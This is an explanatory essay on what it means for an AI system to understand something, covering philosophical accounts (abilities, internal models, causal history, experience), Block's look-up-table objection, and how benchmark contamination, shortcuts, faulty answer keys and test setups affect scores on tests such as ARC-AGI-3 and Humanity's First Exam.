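# Machine understanding: criteria for saying an AI system understands the outside world

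## What it means to say that a system understands something

Machine understanding is the question of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can understand anything, and what would have to be true of it if it did. Computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and linguists all work on this question, and in recent years much of the argument has concerned language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People in the field used the word "understand" long before anyone agreed on its meaning. In 2010 IBM advertised its quiz-playing program Watson as one that "understands natural language with all its ambiguity and complexity". Watson later failed in medicine. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* recounts that one study found it proposing unsafe and incorrect treatments. Claims that a system understands its subject matter because a hospital or school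 that believes them will trust the system with more.

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) offer a vocabulary for making claims about a system's understanding precise. They want people to state which theory of understanding they are using, because some of the disputes are between people who agree on all the facts. They do not defend one theory themselves.

A language model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple numerical units, that engineers train to predict the next piece of text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the steps. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with an identification number. A common tokeniser, for example, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each number into a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes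 the token's possible meanings, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A mechanism in these layers, called attention, mixes in information from the surrounding text, so that the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. Engineers call this design the transformer. The network then outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In training, the software compares those probabilities with the token that came next, adjusts the network's billions of parameters to make that token likelier, and repeats the process over an enormous amount of text. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions, to produce answers that human raters prefer, and to work through problems in steps before responding. The values that the units take while the network processes a given text are its internal activity. Researchers can record all of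 it, and they can train a probe, a small separate model, to detect a given fact from it. Bürger and colleagues, whose work Keller and Eisenmann report, used the activity in one middle layer of a small language model to tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

### The system and the target

Chen and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target of understanding, the thing the system is said to understand, and a claim about it has no definite truth value until someone specifies both. "Language" is too broad a target because it covers English syntax, word meanings and much else, and a system could do well with one and badly with another. The kind of understanding can also change with the target. Understanding a programming language, for example, may have little in common with understanding a person.

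Identifying the system is harder than it looks, because "ChatGPT" and "AI" can each refer to things of quite different scope. Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels.

| Level | What the system includes | Question about AI | Parallel question about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base system | A type of architecture or learning method, before anyone trains an instance of it | Do transformer-based language models understand language? | Do human beings, as a species, understand language? |
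| Trained system | One finished model, with its parameters frozen | Does GPT-3.5 understand English? | Do graduates of a particular language institute understand English? |
| Embedded system | A trained model with tools, the internet or human guidance to draw on as it works | Does GPT-4 understand logic problems when a person prompts it to go step by step? | Do graduates with pencil and paper understand first-order logic? |
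| Distributed system | The model together with its tools or users, as a single unit | Do GPT-4 and the person prompting it, as a unit, understand logic problems? | Does the scientific community understand consciousness? |

An embedded system and a distributed one can contain exactly the same parts. They differ in whether the understanding is credited to the model, working with help, or to the whole team. People naturally credit a scientific community with an understanding that no single member has, and they can credit a distributed system in the same way. But a firm that tests its model alongside an expert user and then advertises what "the model" understands is crediting the model with the team's result. Someone who finds a failure in one trained model and concludes that language models as a class cannot understand is also making a claim about something other than what was tested. Commercial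 products are harder to assess in practice because many of them pass a query to one of several underlying models, and an outsider may be unable to tell which one was tested.

### Two programs that predict a fall

Chen and colleagues imagine two programs to show how people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about understanding. Each program takes a number of seconds and returns the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP reads the answer from a table of observed falls. EQUATION computes it with the Newtonian formula d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

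For a three-second fall near the Earth's surface, where g is about 9.8 metres per second squared, EQUATION returns 0.5 × 9.8 × 3², or 44.1 metres. That would be exact in a vacuum, but air slows a real ball, which might fall only 43 metres. If someone has measured that fall and entered it in the table, LOOK-UP correctly returns 43, while EQUATION is off by more than a metre. With enough cases like this, LOOK-UP is more accurate overall.

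If the table holds only whole seconds, a question about 2.5 seconds separates the two programs. EQUATION returns 0.5 × 9.8 × 2.5², or 30.6 metres, which is close but slightly too high because the formula ignores air resistance. LOOK-UP has no entry and returns nothing. A programmer could patch it with a rule for filling gaps, such as taking the midpoint between the neighbouring entries. But the midpoint between the vacuum distances for two and three seconds (19.6 and 44.1 metres) is 31.9 metres, more than a metre off the vacuum value, because the rule treats distance as growing evenly between entries when it grows with the square of the time. The original scores therefore depend a good deal on the choice of questions, since the unpatched LOOK-UP would score zero on a test made up entirely of half-seconds.

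Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who disagree about which program understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP because, on this scientist's view, test performance at least partly *constitutes* understanding. Dr Decode picks EQUATION, treating test performance only as *evidence* of understanding, which depends on what is inside the program. EQUATION contains a relation between time and distance, while LOOK-UP contains a list. Further experiments will not settle the disagreement, because both scientists have the same facts.

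The distinction between what constitutes understanding and what is only evidence for it matters in practice as well as in thought experiments. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which American law graduates take before they can practise. When a person gets that score, the examiners have reason to infer legal understanding, because people who score that high normally also have legal knowledge, some relevant experience and an ability to handle new cases. A language model could reach the same score without these. Someone who thinks the score constitutes legal understanding can ignore this possibility, but must then accept that GPT-4 understands the law. Most people regard the exam as evidence, so they need a new justification for inferring understanding when the candidate is a machine.

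Chen and colleagues adopt the working assumption that a good account of understanding should shed light on what, if anything, is wrong with LOOK-UP. The worry behind this assumption also motivates two older thought experiments. In John Searle's Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a book of instructions. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds its answers in look-up tables.

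### Abilities, internal models, history and experience

On an ability-based account, to understand something is to have certain abilities. Philosophers have proposed several, including making predictions, solving problems and judging between competing explanations. In practice, AI researchers rely heavily on generalisation, which is success on cases that differ from those in a system's training. By this criterion, EQUATION ranks above LOOK-UP because only EQUATION can handle 2.5 seconds, and we can tell this without inspecting either program. The weakness of the account is that a finite number of successes doesn't establish which ability a system has. EQUATION's success with falls in a vacuum could reflect an ability to predict falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum. More tests narrow the possibilities, but any attribution of an ability goes beyond the tests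 so far. A system that its makers have tuned to a particular test can also score well on it and do poorly on slight variations.

On a model-based account, whether a system understands something depends on what it represents or computes internally. EQUATION and LOOK-UP would differ on this account even if they gave the same answer to every question they were ever asked, because only EQUATION contains the quadratic relation between time and distance. In AI, the internal feature usually proposed is a world model, a representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and guides what the system does. Nobody has settled which internal properties are necessary, and the methods for finding them in a large network are indirect and sometimes unreliable. A more basic difficulty is that having the right representation may not be enough. Suppose research showed that a student's brain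 encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but the student regularly misapplied the law. Most of us would hesitate to say that this student understands it. One remedy is a hybrid account, which requires the system to have the representation and the representation to drive its behaviour.

Either account can add a causal-history requirement that the ability or internal model must have come about through the right connection to its target. (Chen and colleagues call this "etiology".) For example, a program that sorts photographs might label one of them "class 949". The label is about strawberries because the training photographs that carried it showed strawberries, and because the people who labelled them had strawberries in mind. Grounding is whatever connects a word or an internal state to the thing in the world that it is about. The causal-history requirement changes how the two programs compare.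 If the entries in LOOK-UP are real measurements, it has an excellent connection to real falls, including the effects of air, whereas the description of EQUATION doesn't specify where it came from. LOOK-UP's history might therefore justify crediting it with some understanding of a narrow target, but it would still be far too generous to say that the table understands gravity.

The experience requirement adds the condition that understanding involves conscious experience. Chen and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that love is something she cannot yet know about. The daughter can use the word correctly, but according to her mother she lacks an experience she has not yet had. The requirement is somewhat plausible for love and grief, but much less so for falling objects, and it does not readily settle the cases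 of LOOK-UP and EQUATION. Even for love, a more modest reading seems at least as plausible: experience may be the only way to build a good internal model of love, but the understanding lies in the model. On this reading, the requirement becomes a special kind of requirement about causal history. Any version of it is hard to test on a machine because researchers have no widely accepted measure or theory of experience.

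The four ideas can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists arguing over whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has found internal representations of the key features of anxiety, another has excellent test scores, a third has a record of the system's training and interactions with the world, and the last has a theory about whether the system feels anything. All four could be right about their own findings and still disagree about whether the system understands anxiety. Anyone considering the system for prescribing anxiety medication would have to decide which finding mattered, and that decision would depend on an account of understanding as well as on the data.

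### Knowledge, intelligence and consciousness

Knowledge is the closest of three ideas that get confused with understanding. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, repeats a standard example in which an adult tells a child that faulty wiring caused a fire. The child now knows the cause and could tell someone else, but has no idea how faulty wiring sets a house alight. Understanding why something happened requires grasping the explanation as well as knowing the fact. A language model that repeats the sentence about the wiring might be in the child's position or might understand much more, and the repetition doesn't show which. Treating machine understanding as a kind of knowledge raises another problem, because philosophers usually hold that knowing something involves believing it, and whether current AI systems have beliefs is controversial.

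Intelligence is broader than understanding, and people usually attribute it without saying what it is about. A highly intelligent person may understand no Hungarian. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked 303 researchers which criteria mattered when they themselves used the word "intelligence". The researchers chose generalisation most often (86%), followed by adaptability and reasoning (83% each), and only 57% chose language understanding. *А ИИ вообще разумен?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of Undark magazine's interviews with five researchers, reports that the computer scientist Anima Anandkumar considers anything intelligent if it learns from data and adapts to its surroundings. Anandkumar's example is an AI weather model that runs tens of thousands of times faster than traditional methods. Someone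 can accept that such a model is intelligent in this sense and still question whether it understands the atmosphere.

Ned Block distinguished two kinds of consciousness, and *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (Masley, 2026) relies on the distinction. Phenomenal consciousness is first-person experience, what it is like to be someone. Access consciousness is the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once, which an observer could in principle describe fully from outside. A machine might share information widely among its internal processes with no experience at all. The experience requirement concerns phenomenal consciousness, so an argument that a machine has access consciousness does not show that it meets the requirement. If the requirement is correct, an argument that a machine feels nothing counts against its understanding, but otherwise it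 does not.

### What-if questions, degrees and truth

Philosophers often start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts fit together. "Seeing" is a metaphor, which the philosopher James Woodward makes more concrete. As Chen and colleagues summarise his view, someone who understands a thing can answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" The formula for falling objects answers several such questions. If the fall had lasted twice as long, the distance would be four times as great. If the object had been twice as heavy, the distance in a vacuum would be the same, since the formula contains no term for weight. If the fall had taken place on the Moon, where g is about 1.6, the object would fall 7.2 metres in three seconds. EQUATION as described accepts only a time, so somebody would have to change g by hand to get the last answer. LOOK-UP has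 no g to change, so somebody would have to replace its entries one by one after taking new measurements on the Moon.

The test also helps to explain why understanding comes in degrees, since a person or a program may be able to answer a few such questions or many. In Wei's example, a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth in orbit counts as understanding the orbit in a classroom but not in an astrophysics seminar, where the standard is higher. Wei builds a formal logic on this idea, with numbered levels of understanding why something is so. At level 1, the agent has an explanation. At level 2, it also has an explanation of why that explanation works, in this case why a pull towards the Sun should produce an orbit and not a collision. Higher levels represent stricter standards. An agent that meets one standard also meets all the lower ones, and ideal understanding means meeting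 the standard at every level. The logic also has a symbol for one agent understanding better than another why something is so. It leaves open what makes a standard stricter, which depends on the account of understanding. A stricter standard requires more basic principles on a model-based view, a wider range of successes on an ability-based one, more numerous or more direct links to the target if history counts, and richer experience if experience counts.

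A yes-or-no answer about whether an AI system understands something usually depends on an unstated standard. The same chatbot might understand photosynthesis well enough for a school lesson but not for a research laboratory.

A harder dispute is whether the representations that make up someone's understanding must be accurate. Philosophers who think so call understanding "factive". Their opponents point to the idealisations common in science textbooks, such as the frictionless plane, a perfectly smooth slope that has never existed but that students study to learn how real objects slide. Factivists reply that when an idealisation helps, it is because of the accurate information that comes with it. The formula in EQUATION, d = ½gt², leaves out air resistance, so it is strictly false of every fall that anyone has watched outdoors, while the entries in LOOK-UP may all be true. A factivist can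 still prefer EQUATION by saying that its understanding rests on something true, namely what gravity contributes to the fall. Non-factivists will answer that leaving out air resistance is what made gravity's contribution visible. On either view, counting true and false statements is a bad way to measure understanding, because a false internal model does not automatically disqualify an AI system and a long list of accurate facts is not enough to qualify it.

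### How researchers have answered

Most AI researchers once agreed that their programs did useful things but did not understand the data they processed, at least not as people do. Language models ended that agreement. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a field split into two camps. One camp saw evidence of understanding in the models' fluent conversation and in test scores that matched or beat those of people. The other held that a network with no experience of the world had learned the form of language without its meaning. In the paper's example, a model can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt a tickle.

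Mitchell and Krakauer were wary of treating test scores as evidence of understanding. One test presented an argument and asked which of two statements fitted it. For example, the argument might be that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose the vote for life, and the statements that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance. Then a research group noticed that words like "not" helped reveal the right answer. When the group altered the questions to remove this clue, BERT fell to roughly the level of guessing. When high scores are misleading evidence of understanding, the cause is typically a clue of this kind. Mitchell and Krakauer thought that human understanding rests on compact causal models that need little data. They left open whether the vast statistical models inside AI systems might amount to a different kind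 of understanding.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, reports a survey conducted in May and June 2022 among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of 480 people, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Because the question was about what is possible in principle, the answers are weak evidence of how many thought that the models of 2022 understood anything.

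Højer and colleagues asked about existing systems between November 2024 and January 2025, and only 36% of their respondents marked language understanding as something those systems lacked. The researchers concluded that opinion had shifted since 2022. It may have, but the figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the questions differed from those asked in 2022 and the respondents came from a wider range of fields. Leaving a box unticked also doesn't mean that a respondent thought the ability was present. For example, 47% left embodiment unticked, though ChatGPT has no body. About 71% of the same respondents denied that current systems were intelligent. The survey also closed before language models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so it is a poor guide to what its respondents would say now.

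The evidence from 2026 is mostly individual opinion, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still relies on the 2022 survey to show that the field is divided. In the Undark interviews that Antipov summarises, the linguist Emily Bender remains firmly sceptical, arguing that a chatbot produces coherent text and the reader supplies the meaning. Anandkumar sees no reason to deny that machines are intelligent. In *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?*, Downes (2026) reads most of the five interviewees as holding that human and machine intelligence are fundamentally different, and reasonably complains that nobody explains how people attach meaning to words either.

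Several other writers in 2026 grant AI systems some kind of understanding but disagree about which kind. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits current models with "substantial functional understanding in bounded domains" but says they lack the human, experiential kind. Keller and Eisenmann call it premature to dismiss the possibility that language models understand. They argue that the simple goal of predicting text can give rise to complicated processing, much as the evolutionary pressure to survive and reproduce gave rise to territory and friendship. According to Downes's summary of their paper, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz find that language models can form concepts, track the state of the world and grasp unifying principles, though the models run many mechanisms in parallel rather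 than favouring a single neat one, as humans do. Mitchell now speaks of an "alien intelligence". According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she argues that researchers still lack adequate ways to measure it and could adapt the methods psychologists use on babies and animals, who cannot say what they understand.

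## Understanding as ability: the Turing test, look-up tables and benchmarks

On an ability-based account, a system understands a target if and only if it can do the right things with it. What happens inside the system matters only because it produces the ability. Anyone who holds this view still has to decide which abilities count and how reliable they must be, so two people can accept the account and disagree about whether the same chatbot understands a target.

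The best-known source of the view is a game the mathematician Alan Turing described in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth discussing and proposed asking instead how well a machine could do at this game. He predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the two correctly after five minutes of questions.

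Turing was writing about thinking, and Chen and colleagues note that his test gives an account of understanding only if someone extends it. Turing partly did this himself by comparing the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks the author of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The author answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the author replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. A student who had only memorised answers would struggle here because the examiner bases each question on the previous answer.

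Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work also supports treating understanding as an ability. He held that, in most cases, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. On the corresponding view of understanding, people understand "bottle" if they can use the word appropriately in different contexts, such as asking for a bottle, complaining that one is empty or correcting a child who applies the word to a cup. Wittgenstein denied that this requires any particular representation in the speaker's head. Chatbots use "bottle" very well in text, but his examples of use also include fetching things and building with them. A program that only writes takes part in a fraction of that use, so its success could show at most that it understands how the word works in writing.

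### Block's objection

The philosopher Ned Block published the standard objection to such accounts in 1981, and philosophers now call the machine in it Blockhead. (Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had raised the same possibility in 1956.) The argument goes like this:

1. A test of fixed length, such as an hour, leaves room for only a finite number of conversations, because people can type only so much in that time.
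2. So programmers could in principle write down every conversation of that length in which the machine's side is sensible.
3. A machine could store the whole list. After each message from the judge, it would find a stored conversation that begins exactly as this one has gone so far, and print the next line.
4. The machine would pass the test, whatever the judge typed.
5. The machine understands nothing. It matches strings of characters and copies out what follows, and any insight in its replies belongs to the programmers.
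6. Therefore a system can be able to converse sensibly without understanding, and its internal workings matter to whether it understands.

Block concluded only that some internal structures do not produce intelligence, which leaves open that many others do.

Generalisation distinguished EQUATION from LOOK-UP, the two programs that predict falls, but it doesn't help here because Block stipulates that his table has no gaps. A defender of the ability-based account can reject premise 5 and say that the machine does understand English, at least for an hour. Few people find this believable, but their intuition may come from picturing a table of ordinary size, when Block's is far larger.

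Suppose the judge types 20 words a minute and that, at each point, ten words would make a sensible continuation. The programmers need only one good reply to each thing the judge might say, so the number of entries depends only on what the judge might type. After 80 words, four minutes into the test, there are 10⁸⁰ possibilities, which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe. After five minutes there are 10¹⁰⁰, and a table that stored each entry on a single atom would need about 10²⁰ universes.

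Ten continuations is a low guess, because a judge can also type nonsense. If the judge may pick any of 20,000 common words in any order, there are 20,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁰, possible 100-word sequences. The number of sequences exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe by the 19th word. By comparison, a language model with a trillion parameters contains 10¹² numbers.

Some defenders of the account therefore reply that only machines that someone could build count against a theory of understanding. Whether this works depends on what they are defending. Someone who holds that understanding *is* the ability to converse makes a claim about every conceivable case, much as a definition of "triangle" covers triangles too large to draw. One coherent counterexample refutes that claim, and a bigger universe containing Block's table is coherent. So the reply fails against the argument that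 Block intended.

The reply works much better as a defence of the Turing test as evidence. In this universe, no machine can get through five minutes of unrestricted questions by looking up whole conversations. A machine that gets through them must have some way of producing suitable replies to messages that nobody prepared for, so the judge has learned something about how it works. A defender could also build the size limit into the account by requiring a system to converse well while storing far less than a table would. That excludes Blockhead, but the amount a system stores is a fact about its internals, so the account is no longer purely about ability.

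### What a benchmark score can hide

The argument from size applies only to tests in which the judge can ask anything. Most claims about AI systems rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. A benchmark might have a few hundred questions, so a look-up table of its answers would fit on a sheet of paper.

Language models train on a large part of the public internet, so the answers to a benchmark posted there may be in the training text. Test designers try to prevent this by keeping questions private. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its newest benchmark, explains why privacy may not be enough. In the foundation's earlier tests, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation noticed that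 the model's written reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. The puzzle files use those codes, but the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark. The foundation infers that the training data contained a good deal of ARC material. It also points out that a developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning, until little in the private puzzles is new to the model.

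This kind of practice is legitimate by an ability-based standard. A person who had worked through a million grid puzzles would understand grid puzzles very well. But the puzzles were meant to measure how a solver copes with something new, and heavy practice makes them a bad measure of that. Chen and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

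A model can also take a shortcut, as BERT did when it relied on words like "not" to pick the right answer. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a subtler case. The researchers found that language models' moral ratings matched people's on 30 scenarios, then changed a few words in each to shift its meaning. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two about equally. The original match was therefore weak evidence that the models followed the moral point. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so the finding is better evidence about the test than about current systems.

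The answer key may be wrong too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible. A system that understood physics perfectly would lose marks on those questions, so matching the key on all 99 would be somewhat suspicious.

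All of these problems except the faulty key tend to make a system look better than it is. It is also a mistake to conclude from a bad score that an ability is missing. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence (what someone can do) from performance (what they do on a given occasion). *Agentic Large Language Models* borrows an example from the psychologist Chaz Firestone, in which a child fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the experimenter's wording. A model can similarly fail because of the prompt's format or a limit on the length of its answer. Comparisons with people are often uneven too. Experimenters may give human volunteers instructions and practice trials but give the model only the question. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "anthropocentric bias" for dismissing an ability because a machine doesn't show it in a recognisably human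 way, or for holding machines to standards that people would not meet.

### Defining a concept and using it

Examiners infer from a few dozen questions that a student could handle thousands of others. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works for people and how it could fail for machines. People misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two well-chosen questions expose the mistake.

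In the formal version, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let c be the correct interpretation and H the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions, S, such that any f in H that agrees with c on every question in S must equal c. A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly therefore interprets the concept correctly. But a machine's interpretation might lie outside H, and then it could agree with c on every question in S and still differ from c elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

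The researchers used definitions as their keystone. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as haiku and slant rhyme, nine ideas from game theory such as the zero-sum game, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing something because of what one has already put into it. They tested seven models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Each model had to define every concept. It also had to judge whether examples were instances of the concept, write an instance that met extra conditions, and edit a text so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

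The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. The paper reports a 55% failure rate on the judging task, but on a scale where 100% is no better than a coin toss, so the models got about 28% of those answers wrong. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to follow it when completing a poem, and then recognised that its own words didn't rhyme.

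The researchers had each model produce an example and then judge it in a separate query, to see whether the models were consistently mistaken or just inconsistent. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted about 32% of the time. The rate for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, was under 2%, so not all language models contradict themselves as often as GPT-4o did.

The argument depends on definitions being a keystone for people, which is doubtful. Many students can recite a definition they can't apply, and Turing's oral examination is meant to catch them. Mancoridis and colleagues had no human comparison group. They give examples of failures that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. The rhyme is convincing, but I expect less agreement about accismus (pretending to refuse something one wants), or about whether the writer of a Reddit post shows "naive cynicism". The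 researchers settled the right answers for the Reddit posts by a majority vote of three experts. They also tried a stricter keystone, which added several correct judgements to the definition, but it improved the models' results on further questions only modestly. For these seven models, then, a correct definition was poor evidence that they could use the concept.

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) adapted the design to the coloured-grid puzzles and tested five newer models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese models MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. For each of 400 puzzles, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge which of five examples followed it, invent a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The models solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five of these other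 tasks on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, no model passed all five on more than 8%.

Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of five unrelated tasks would pass all five only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues also report that when a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, the wrong answer agreed with the program in only 21% of cases. I don't think this figure adds much, because an answer that breaks the rule can hardly agree with a correct program for it. A follow-up with GPT-5.4 is more informative. The researchers took 20 puzzles on which it had passed all five tasks and tested it ten more times on each, mostly with fresh examples. It failed at least once on 15 of the 20.

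The models mostly worked at low reasoning effort and did each task in a new session, without access to the program they had written. Beger and colleagues did not measure how people do on the same five tasks. Still, an ordinary puzzle score is not enough to show that one of these models understands a rule and can do more than apply it forwards.

Extra reasoning doesn't always fix such failures. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on falsified definitions of technical terms. In 78 cases, both of the models that reason before answering accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. Sometimes a model identified the flaw in its written reasoning and accepted the definition anyway. Some of the changes were subtle enough to fool people too.

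### ARC-AGI-3: learning the rules of a new game

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 so that practice on old puzzles would help less. It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they require only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a program that blindly tries everything scores badly.

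People can solve every game in the set. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1%. Scores then rose very quickly, but they also came to depend on how testers connected the model to the game.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models at launch | March 2026 | under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
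| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November scores on the standard setup in two 2026 newsletters, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming a setup, but the score is so far above 79% that it presumably came from an adapted one. If so, Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on one setup and loses to it on the other.

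The setups differ mostly in memory. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning. The adapted setup preserves the reasoning between actions, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses long sessions. This difference affected scores more than reasoning effort did. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the standard setup at maximum effort.

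If an experimenter wiped a person's memory after every move and left them only a notepad, we would blame a bad result on the experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July looks like a case of this. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributed the low score to the generic setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepted that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them, but ruled out software built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

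ARC Prize nevertheless keeps the standard setup, because it allows companies to be compared like for like and because the foundation thinks a truly general system should manage with notes alone. That seems reasonable as long as people don't compare scores from different setups. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the setups differed. On the same setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months, which is remarkable enough.

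On an ability-based account, these results are good evidence that the leading models can come to understand the rules of a small, unfamiliar game. On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. Stored answers or blind search would not easily produce this result. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls the system impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says the key question is how robustly it can model new situations.

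The benchmark is narrow, though. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Systems built for the purpose can also do well at them. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scores on the standard setup, though the contest's conditions were different. That result doesn't show that the winning entry understands as much as Astra does about anything else. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

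### Humanity's First Exam: getting easy things right every time

A model that masters a new game may still fail at something a child could do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer, often in about a minute. One shows a picture and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, each made up of an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but not the difficulty. At least one of a panel of models had failed each question earlier in 2026, so the exam concentrates on known weaknesses. The researchers gave each question to each of 18 models six times.

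The five best models were GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 Neon, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, and they answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under a stricter measure, a model gets credit for a family of four questions only if it answers each question correctly on all four tries, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92%.

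As with the grid puzzles, part of the fall comes from combining many answers. A model that was right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get all 16 answers right in only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of families. The actual figure of 86% means that the errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra is an extreme case, with an average 97.9% chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times. So its results rarely vary between tries, and most of its errors are on questions it gets wrong every time.

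Kelly and colleagues argue that the models rarely lack the underlying ability, because nearly all of them got at least one answer out of 16 right in nearly every family. This is a weak standard, since someone guessing the number of mugs would probably get it right within 16 tries. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model in the main comparison, meets the standard in 99% of families but gets all 16 answers right in only 19%.

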